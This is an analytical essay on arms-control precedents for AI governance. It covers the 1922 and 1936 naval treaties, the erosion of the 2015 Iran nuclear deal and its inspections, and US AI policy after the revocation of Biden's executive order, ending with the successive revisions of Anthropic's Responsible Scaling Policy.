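| Power | Battleship tonnage allowed | Aircraft carrier tonnage allowed | Unfinished or planned battleships given up | Older battleships to scrap at once |
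|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 13 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 4 | 20 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 14 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None | None |

The halt began on 12 November 1921. Britain could build two battleships during it, and France and Italy could start some replacements in 1927. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. After the halt, the powers could replace ships that had reached 20 years of age. A schedule set how many ships Britain, the United States and Japan could start building each year and which old ships they had to scrap in return.

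The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect. The parties only had to tell one another the dates and dimensions of each new ship. A battleship was hard to hide, since it spent years on a slipway, but its builders could easily understate its weight.

In 1930, a year before battleship building could resume, the five powers met in London and extended the halt to the end of 1936. In the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to retire nine more old battleships and, for the first time, to limit their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The extension was a large concession, because the Washington schedule would have let Britain and the United States each lay down ten battleships between 1931 and 1936.

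### Where the effort went

Aircraft carriers were the only large warships that the treaty let all five navies go on building. Each power could also convert two of the hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, instead of the usual 27,000. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan turned two of its own cancelled ships into the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and used both in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Navies would have developed carriers without a treaty, but perhaps not such large ones so early, when most admirals saw them as support for battleships.

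Navies put more of their effort into cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Navies built up to the limits on size and guns. Hardly any such ships existed in 1922, but by 1930 the negotiators in London thought it necessary to cap them at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

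The competition in cruisers also divided Britain and the United States, which had just settled their dispute over battleships. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers, and Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, places the low point in relations between the two countries just after it. A cap on the compute used to train AI models might also shift effort elsewhere. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI developers under such a cap to keep improving their systems through better data and algorithms. Finke treats the Washington treaty as a precedent because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet built.

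Some governments also cheated on weight. Italy's Zara-class heavy cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over the limit, and Japan's Myōkō class was about a tenth over. Japan declared its later Mogami class at 8,500 tons when the true figure was about 11,000. The hidden tonnage was small compared with fleets of several hundred thousand tons. Japan evaded the limits more cleverly with the Mogami class's guns. It built the ships as light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, which the 1930 treaty allowed, but designed them to take 8-inch guns, which it installed once it was free of the treaty.

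### Japan's notice

Many Japanese naval officers resented a ratio that gave Japan three-fifths of the American or British tonnage. On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for notice to end the treaty in 1936, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered his government's notice. The notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), gave no reason, and the treaty required none. Saito explained separately that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios and to abolish or strictly limit offensive warships (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they all refused. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*).

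Japan's notice alone ended the treaty for all five powers. By then Britain and the United States had little wish to build warships against each other, but they lost their mutual limits too. The treaty required the parties to hold a conference within a year of the notice. It opened in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the following month.

Both sides used the two years to prepare. In January 1936 Britain approved a schedule of ten new battleships to start by 1940–41, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. British yards laid down the first two on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty lapsed. Japanese designers were meanwhile working on the *Yamato*, which a naval yard laid down in November 1937. The ship weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japan broke no promise by designing it before 1937 or building it afterwards. The notice period did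 not prevent a breakout, but because of it Japan's rivals did not have to improvise as the American weapons laboratories did in 1961.

### The escalator clause

The United States, Britain and France signed the replacement treaty in London on 25 March 1936. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told senators it was regrettable that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did nothing to reduce total tonnage.

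The 1936 treaty still limited the size of individual ships, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. A battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons, or a carrier 23,000. The parties could not start any heavy cruisers before 1943, which stopped them from building the ships navies had favoured in the 1920s as a substitute for battleships. Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and send the others the details of each ship at least four months before laying it down.

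The negotiators expected that Japan might build bigger ships, so they included an escalator clause. If an outside power authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, any party could give the others notice of how far it wished to depart from the limits and why. The parties then had three months to consult and keep the departure small. After that, each could exceed the size limits as far as it thought its security required, but it still had to share the particulars of its ships. An outsider's oversized ship could therefore loosen some rules without ending the treaty, whereas Japan's notice had ended the Washington treaty. The 1930 treaty had contained a rougher version of the clause for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, because France and Italy had not accepted limits on those.

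The gun limit lapsed first, under a separate condition. The treaty set a maximum of 14 inches, which would revert to 16 unless all the Washington powers accepted it by 1 April 1937, and they did not. The United States then asked the other four governments to keep the lower limit anyway, as recorded in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Japan refused, and the Americans fitted 16-inch guns to their new battleships. Britain had already committed itself to 14-inch guns and kept them, so its new battleships went to war with smaller guns than Germany's *Bismarck*.

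In February 1938 the three signatories asked Japan whether it was building ships above the limits. Japan declined to answer, saying that no fair disarmament treaty existed, according to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*. Only an actual oversized ship could trigger the clause, and nobody could prove there was one. Hull (1938) admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" but held that Japan's silence itself affected American security, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, a telegram that President Roosevelt approved. The French could not confirm the reports of oversized ships either. US State Department officials proposed to say that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. The reports were correct, as the *Yamato* had already been under construction for four months. The clause would have worked better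 if refusing to share information had been enough to trigger it.

At first the Americans wanted no new limit. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported the case against this in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that even a high limit was better than none. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and had to tell them what it planned to build. The French feared that a race in battleships would spread to smaller ships.

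Hull gave way and named 45,000 tons as the lowest limit he could accept (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). He wrote in May that the United States had agreed to any limit largely because of the British arguments. The three governments signed a protocol adopting the new limit on 30 June and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that Germany had signed a similar protocol and that Britain would for the present build nothing above 40,000 tons (Hansard (1938)).

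This preserved a little restraint. The parties raised only the battleship limit and kept those on carriers, submarines and cruisers, as the clause intended. But the United States had chosen 45,000 tons after studying its own needs, so the ceiling hardly constrained it. Germany was already breaking the old limit with the *Bismarck*, which it declared at 35,000 tons and built at more than 41,000, and it renounced its naval agreement with Britain in April 1939. The new ceiling was in force for 14 months before the war, and mostly held among three countries that were unlikely to fight one another. Japanese naval circles told reporters that they would have to build bigger ships if others did (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*), so the decision gave Japan an excuse for building them, which it had already begun to do.

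### What the treaties saved and cost

The three largest navies gave up 31 unfinished or planned battleships in 1922. Four became carriers, and the other 27 never entered service. Some were far along when work stopped. The American *Washington* was about three-quarters complete, and the navy sank her as a target in 1924.

The saving in money is harder to attribute to the treaty. By Miller's figures, British naval spending fell from £80.8 million in 1921/2 to £56.2 million the following year, then stayed between £52 million and £60 million until 1930/1. Spending over those nine years was about £224 million lower than if it had stayed at the 1921/2 level, but this overstates the treaty's effect. Spending had already nearly halved in the two years before, and since 1919 British governments had planned on the assumption that no major war would come within ten years. The clearest direct effect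 was on orders, as British yards had nearly £12 million of naval work in hand before the conference and £721,000 six months after the signing.

Most shipyards could build a hull, but only a few firms could make thick armour or a battleship's gun turrets, and merchant ships needed neither. In 1926 Britain had five armour plants, and a member of Parliament pointed out that one of them could supply all the cruisers Britain was allowed until 1931 (Hansard (1926)). The Admiralty kept all five going by sharing small orders among them at higher prices. The arrangement was meant to last until battleship building resumed in 1931, but the London treaty postponed that until 1937.

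By 1933 the government's supply planners listed only three makers of armour, partly because firms had merged. Vickers-Armstrong was the only firm that could make heavy gun turrets. In 1938 the Admiralty turned to Czechoslovakia for armour because British makers could not supply enough. The shortage of work also led the main warship builders to form a secret committee in 1926 to fix prices. Miller found that it became a sophisticated profiteering group during rearmament. The Admiralty did not close it down until 1941.

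The treaties caused only part of this decline. In 1920, more than a year before the conference, Admiral Beatty, then head of the navy, warned that skilled warship workers were dispersing. The war had left Britain with about 200 more slipways than in 1913, trade was weak, and almost a third of shipyard workers were unemployed by the end of 1923. In 1925 a leader of the Scottish shipbuilders named the treaty as one of several causes, according to Papers Past. The planners' list of ruined or shrunken arms firms also includes makers of rifles and shells, whose business the naval limits hardly affected.

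Rearmament was fast once it began. British yards laid down five battleships in 1937, and spending on all the armed services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. Miller concludes that warships still took longer and cost more than they should have, and blames the Cabinet for ignoring advice to clear the bottlenecks early.

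The 1930 treaty's rule on submarines had no end date. It required them to put a merchant ship's crew in safety before sinking the ship. The rule remained law, and Germany accepted it in 1936, but in the Second World War Germany, the United States and others sank merchant ships without warning.

### Whether the treaties weakened those who kept them

The 1922 halt in battleship building probably did not weaken Britain relative to its rivals, and it may have helped. Critics say that Britain and the United States disarmed while Japan prepared. The usual reply is that neither democracy would have built much anyway. This is convincing for Britain in the 1920s, given its debts and its assumption of ten years' peace, but much less so for the United States, which had battleships under construction in 1921. Without the treaty, though, Japan would have gone on building as well, and Britain would have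 had to join a race it could not afford or fall behind.

American behaviour after the 1920s also supports the reply. The United States did not build up to its limits, and Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty size only in 1934. The Washington treaty had also forbidden new fortifications on American islands in the western Pacific, which critics counted among its worst terms. After the treaty lapsed, the House of Representatives refused in 1939 to fund even harbour improvements at Guam.

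The 1930 extension is harder to defend. Britain would probably not have laid down all ten of the battleships it gave up, since the Depression was cutting government budgets. But even three or four would have given the armour and turret makers steady work in their worst years, and new ships in the late 1930s would have eased the strain on a fleet made up mostly of First World War ships. The extension saved money when governments badly needed it, but it also delayed British rearmament and raised its prices, which used up some of the savings.

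Slow construction limited the damage. The first new British battleship took almost four years to build, and the *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, nearly five years after the limits ended. Rivals therefore had time to respond even though some of their factories had closed.

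## The Iran nuclear deal after the US withdrawal of 2018

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to shrink its nuclear programme and accept unusually thorough inspections. In return, the others would lift most of their economic sanctions. The United States left in May 2018. The other parties stayed, but the deal failed piece by piece until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The naval treaties gave their parties time to respond to cheating mainly because battleships took years to build. The 2015 negotiators instead decided they wanted a year and set the deal's limits to provide it.

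### A year's warning

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, an amount the Arms Control Association (2024) puts at about 25 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent.

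Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of the seven. It has 191 atoms left at 3.67 per cent enrichment, 35 at 20 per cent, 12 at 60 per cent and 8 at 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. Real plants waste some uranium-235, but the pattern holds. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed for weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. Breakout time therefore depends on the size and enrichment level of a country's uranium stockpile, as well as the number and quality of its centrifuges.

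The deal limited all of these. The main terms, from the text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), were:

| Subject | Limit or check | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium at that level | 15 years |
| Enriching centrifuges | 5,060 first-generation machines, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No uranium | 15 years |
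| Centrifuge parts | Inspectors monitor production | 20 years |
| Uranium mills | Inspectors monitor output | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit places that a state has not declared as nuclear. By January 2016 Iran had got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016). American officials estimated that these steps lengthened breakout time from two or three months to a year.

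That estimate apparently assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly catch it. A secret plant was the likelier route, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* points out. The estimate also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a bomb. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified in March 2023 that Iran would need several months to produce an actual weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2023). Breakout time is still useful for comparing one year with another, because these gaps stayed roughly the same while the deal decayed.

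### Breach by instalments

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and he reimposed sanctions. He did not use the deal's procedure for complaints, and inspectors had found that Iran was keeping within its main limits. European governments set up a payment channel to keep some trade with Iran going, but hardly any companies used it because they had more to lose in the American market.

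Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year. On 8 May 2019 it began to drop them in steps, usually about 60 days apart, and said it would reverse each step if it got the promised economic benefits. In July it exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile and the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment, though it enriched only to about 4.5 per cent. It abandoned the limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November and renounced the cap on centrifuge numbers in January 2020. Iran could claim a legal basis for dropping the limits gradually, because the deal's text recorded its position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

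Iran then took larger steps away from the deal in response to attacks. In November 2020 assassins killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and within days parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the extra inspections. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021 and stopped the extra inspections on 23 February. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz, it started enriching to 60 per cent.

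President Biden's government opened indirect talks that month on restoring the deal, but they failed. By October 2023 the stockpile had reached 4,486 kilograms, about 15 times the limit, according to SIPRI. Inspectors had also found traces of uranium enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow, which Iran attributed to "unintended fluctuations".

The best-known estimates of breakout time show the same trend. The 2021 figure comes from *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, gave the 2018 and 2023 figures in testimony that Good Morning America reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the 2022 and 2025 figures.

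| Date | State of the deal | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | None yet | 2 to 3 months |
| 2018 | In force, as the United States left | About 12 months |
| 2021 | Main limits broken, extra inspections ended | A couple of months |
| March 2022 | Talks on restoring it | As little as one week |
| February 2023 | Talks over | About 12 days |
| May 2025 | Ordinary inspections only | Probably less than one week |

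The apparent improvement between 2022 and 2023 probably wasn't real, because officials rounded their figures and made different assumptions. By then Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb between two routine inspections.

### What the inspectors could still see

Inspectors depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment are, kept through visits, seals and cameras. If the record breaks, they can still count what a country shows them, but they cannot tell whether anything is missing.

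Iran also cut back monitoring in stages. From February 2021 inspectors could no longer check centrifuge workshops, uranium mills or undeclared sites. Iran left the cameras running for a time but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it removed all the monitoring equipment that the deal had introduced. The IAEA concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it could never restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

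Inspectors could keep track of Iran's uranium for much longer, because an older safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty still bound Iran. They visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and one of the Natanz plants on 11 June, so they could estimate that on 13 June Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

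Israel began bombing that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. There has been no good estimate of breakout time since. Particle's *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, a news digest, gives an American estimate of nine to twelve months, but that includes the time to build a usable device, so it cannot go in the last row of the table.

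The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after American–Iranian talks in Geneva that the IAEA's director general had attended. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). They failed to agree on the details by the 17 August deadline. By early December the naval commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard was saying that the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and promising to break an American blockade, while the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the memorandum an "available basis" for new talks (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

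### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected that it might fail, so they included a remedy that diplomats called snapback. Imposing UN sanctions normally requires a Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under snapback, any party that believed another was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it passed none, six earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force automatically. A veto of the new resolution would therefore restore the sanctions instead of blocking them.

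A party could invoke the snapback clause if it believed a breach had occurred, without having to prove it. This avoided the problem that the naval powers had with their escalator clause in 1938, when nobody could prove that Japan was building oversized ships.

Its speed also suited the deal as designed. A complaint could spend up to 35 days in the deal's own dispute procedure and 30 more at the Council. With a breakout time of a year, sanctions would return about ten months before Iran could have its material. By 2022 the same procedure would have taken roughly nine times as long as the breakout. (An AI agreement with a response window of weeks would face this problem from its first day.)

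The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members answered that it had given up that status by leaving the deal, and they ignored the sanctions that it claimed to have restored. Britain, France and Germany had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but went no further for more than five years.

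One reason for waiting was that Iran could breach the deal in part, but under snapback the Council could restore only all six resolutions or none. No single Iranian breach seemed serious enough to justify ending what was left of the deal, and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments.

The clause also had an expiry date, 18 October 2025, after which the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. Like New START's, the date was known years ahead, and it forced a decision that the Europeans might otherwise have kept postponing. They notified the Council at the end of August and offered a delay if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, as Arms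 Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reported.

The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions did. On 9 September, twelve days into the 30-day period, Araghchi and the IAEA's director general signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran said it would suspend the agreement once the sanctions returned. It let inspectors into some undamaged sites, then formally ended the agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran. We cannot know whether Iran would have carried out the agreement, and it had an obvious reason to sign before the deadline and stall afterwards.

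The gains from snapback were mostly legal. Iran is again under an open-ended Security Council order to suspend enrichment, and the IAEA has a renewed mandate to report on it, as the UK government (2026) noted. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, according to AFP (2026). But Russia and China, which voted against the referral, do not accept that the sanctions are in force, and either can veto new measures. The economic effect of snapback was probably small, since American sanctions had already driven most large companies out of Iran.

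The snapback clause worked exactly as written, but once the Europeans had used it, they could no longer threaten to, and Iran had no reason to bargain over it. That was a poor result, though the clause was only partly responsible, since nobody in 2015 had designed it to bring inspectors back into bombed buildings.

### What the deal left behind

The IAEA estimated the total cost of verifying the deal at €10.4 million a year. More than a year after the inspectors lost access, every proposal about Iran's uranium still started from their figure of 440.9 kilograms. Without it, negotiators would not know how much Iran had to dilute or hand over.

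The baseline has since become less useful. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency can no longer say how large the stockpile is or where it is. It might still repair the uranium record, because it knows how much there was and could measure what remains. It has no comparable starting figure for centrifuges, because it last checked the workshops in February 2021.

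The two gaps make each other worse, since a country with hidden uranium and an unknown number of centrifuges needs only a small building to enrich in. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 they still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In 2021 Iran had stopped applying a rule that would have required it to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

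Iran's engineers would still have known how to run advanced centrifuges if Iran had diluted its extra uranium and dismantled its extra machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials concluded that even a full return to the deal would have left Iran with a breakout time of less than a year. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, said in 2021 that without its experience with advanced centrifuges, Iran would probably have had to attempt a breakout with less efficient machines.

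The deal had let Iran keep some of this capacity. It allowed research on advanced centrifuges, and it put the surplus machines into monitored storage at Natanz instead of destroying them. Iran might not have signed without these concessions. They did little harm while the deal held, but they made the later breaches easier.

The physical change to the reactor at Arak lasted years longer than Iran's promise to limit enrichment. The reactor could have produced plutonium, the other bomb material. Before the deal took effect, Iran removed the reactor's core and filled the openings with concrete. In June 2025, after every limit on enrichment had ended, the rebuilt reactor was still unfinished and contained no nuclear material.

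Iran and Western governments each have reasons to distrust the other and hold back. Iran had accepted inspections and still lost the economic benefits when the US president decided to withdraw. Its declared sites were then bombed, twice while talks with Washington were under way. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Western governments' grievances include nuclear material that Iran never declared and five years of refused access. A new deal would need more intrusive checks than the old one, just when Iran has most reason to refuse them.

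Some of the 2015 deal's text remains useful. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cited a report by the broadcaster Al Arabiya that Qatar and Pakistan were proposing in November 2026 to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent again. But on 11 November RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran still refused to send its stockpile abroad, although it had done so under the 2015 deal.

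The deal kept Iran's breakout time near a year from January 2016 until the second half of 2019, and well above a week for another year or two. By 2022 it had fallen to a week, compared with two or three months just before the deal. That before-and-after comparison overstates the deal's failure, because Iran could have made the same advances without it. It would probably have made them sooner, since it already held about 200 kilograms of 20 per cent uranium before the interim agreement of 2013. Even if nobody had left the deal, its limits on centrifuges were due to start expiring in January 2026, so breakout time would have been shrinking by now.

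### Was this graceful degradation?

For almost three years after the US withdrawal, the deal weakened in steps, which engineers would call graceful degradation. Iran first kept to all the limits, then publicly broke them one at a time by modest amounts, while inspectors kept taking measurements. Breakout time fell over months, and until early 2021 Iran could have reversed nearly everything it had done.

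The inspections survived partly because of the deal's design and partly because they suited Iran. The deal had several parties, so one departure did not end it, and its wording allowed partial breach. Iran's breaches could put pressure on Europe only if Europe could see them and believe the numbers, and the IAEA's reports made that possible. When small breaches brought no relief, Iran began to use the inspections themselves as a bargaining chip. Inspections that continue because the violator finds them useful can end when they are no longer useful to it.

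The other objection is that gradual failure made it easy to do nothing. Each Iranian step was too small to justify snapback, the Trump administration expected pressure to produce a better deal, and the Europeans had little to offer while American sanctions stayed in place. By the time serious talks began in April 2021, inspectors had lost access to the centrifuge workshops. The slow decline gave the parties a chance to repair the deal, which a sudden collapse would not have done, but they wasted that chance. This counts more against the parties than the design, but anyone who ranks plans by how gently they fail should also ask who would make the repairs and whether they would want to.

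The later failure was much less graceful. After 2021 only the ordinary safeguards agreement remained, and nearly all inspections under it ended on a single day in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026. Bushehr is undamaged, runs on Russian fuel and has never been the main worry.

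## US AI rules that rested on executive orders and company pledges

Like the Iran deal, which Congress never approved as a treaty, the first broad US rules on advanced AI could be undone by one president. President Biden issued them as an executive order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so people working under the order had about six months' warning that it might be revoked.

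Revoking an order cancels its instructions but does not undo work that officials have already finished. By January 2025 agencies had published reports, hired staff and signed agreements with companies. A second order, three days after the revocation, required officials to review all of this and to suspend or rewrite whatever conflicted with the new government's policy. Because officials decided separately whether to keep each part, the episode is a fair test of which parts of a policy survive a hostile successor.

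### The order, part by part

The order's most novel requirement was that developers report large training runs to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to disclose any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order, which ended the duty to report.

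California revived part of the federal order. A state law known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the state law does not give officials notice of planned or ongoing training runs, as the federal order would have, and it does not require companies to report their clusters. The lack of cluster reporting may prove the most serious gap if governments ever want to limit training. An official record of the largest clusters, which the Commerce Department had barely begun to compile, would give inspectors a starting figure, as the IAEA's count of Iran's uranium did.

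The AI Safety Institute did better. The Commerce Department set it up within days of the order, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In 2024 Congress gave it up to $10 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. That October a group of companies and nonprofits, including both developers, asked Congress to establish the institute in law. A Senate committee had already approved a bill to do so, but Congress never passed it.

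In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety." The center had lost its first director, but it kept the voluntary testing agreements, so the government could still test models before their release. It went on studying whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also began assessing foreign models, and that autumn it published a critical assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. No statute had created the institute, so Lutnick could make the change by announcement, and he could have closed it the same way.

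The order also directed the White House budget office to write rules for the government's own use of AI. The office's March 2024 memorandum required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, list its uses of AI, and test any system that affected people's safety or rights. Trump's budget office replaced the memorandum in April 2025. It kept the officers, the lists and much of the testing but dropped the passages on equity. It had little choice but to keep some version, because laws from 2020 and 2022 require the budget office to guide agencies on AI and the agencies to keep the lists.

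Standards work survived with the fewest changes. NIST had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023, after Congress asked for one, and under Biden's order it added a companion on generative AI. The Trump administration withdrew neither, but in its July 2025 AI plan it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the guide. By then Texas, a Republican-led state, had passed a law that gives companies a legal defence if they follow the companion, so withdrawing the companion would have hurt businesses there.

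### What the companies promised

In July 2023, before the order, seven AI companies voluntarily committed at the White House to test models before release, guard them against theft and develop ways to label AI-made content. Other companies joined later. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they set themselves.

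No executive order had created these pledges, so revoking one did not end them. Four months after Trump took office, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still cited both sets as commitments it was helping to meet. One of the pledges was to publish frameworks, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting one. It also reports that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

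The promise to stop has done worse, and Anthropic's policy shows how, because the company has published every edition.

### How a promise to pause changed

The first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as added processing power. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

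| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Stop training until they are | Use stopgap measures, and stop training models at least as capable until security is ready | Delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards |
| If rivals do without safeguards | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments | May lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation | Stronger safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry |
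| Public account of the risks | Test results where possible | Summaries of reports on tests and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic loosened its policy well before rewriting it in February 2026. After the first year it admitted some lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field had not built in the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that these lapses had added little risk. The second edition, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level before it reached the level below. The company had sensible reasons for each change, such as the poor quality of rushed tests, but more than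 once it changed its rules to match its practice.

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy still contained a duty to pause. That month Anthropic put the next level's safeguards in place for its newest models, so outsiders never learned whether it would have paused without them. At the start of 2026, Mengesha could still describe the leading companies' policies as containing firm commitments to halt if safeguards were missing. Anthropic dropped its commitment on 24 February.

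Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models did too well on quick tests of biological knowledge for it to call them safe, but laboratory studies that might have shown real danger took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that the most capable models would need, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers.

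Williams and Freund add a fourth reason, which also applies to other regimes. If crossing a threshold triggers costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a motive not to notice that it has done so. The same motive would exist under a law, unless someone other than the company did the measuring.

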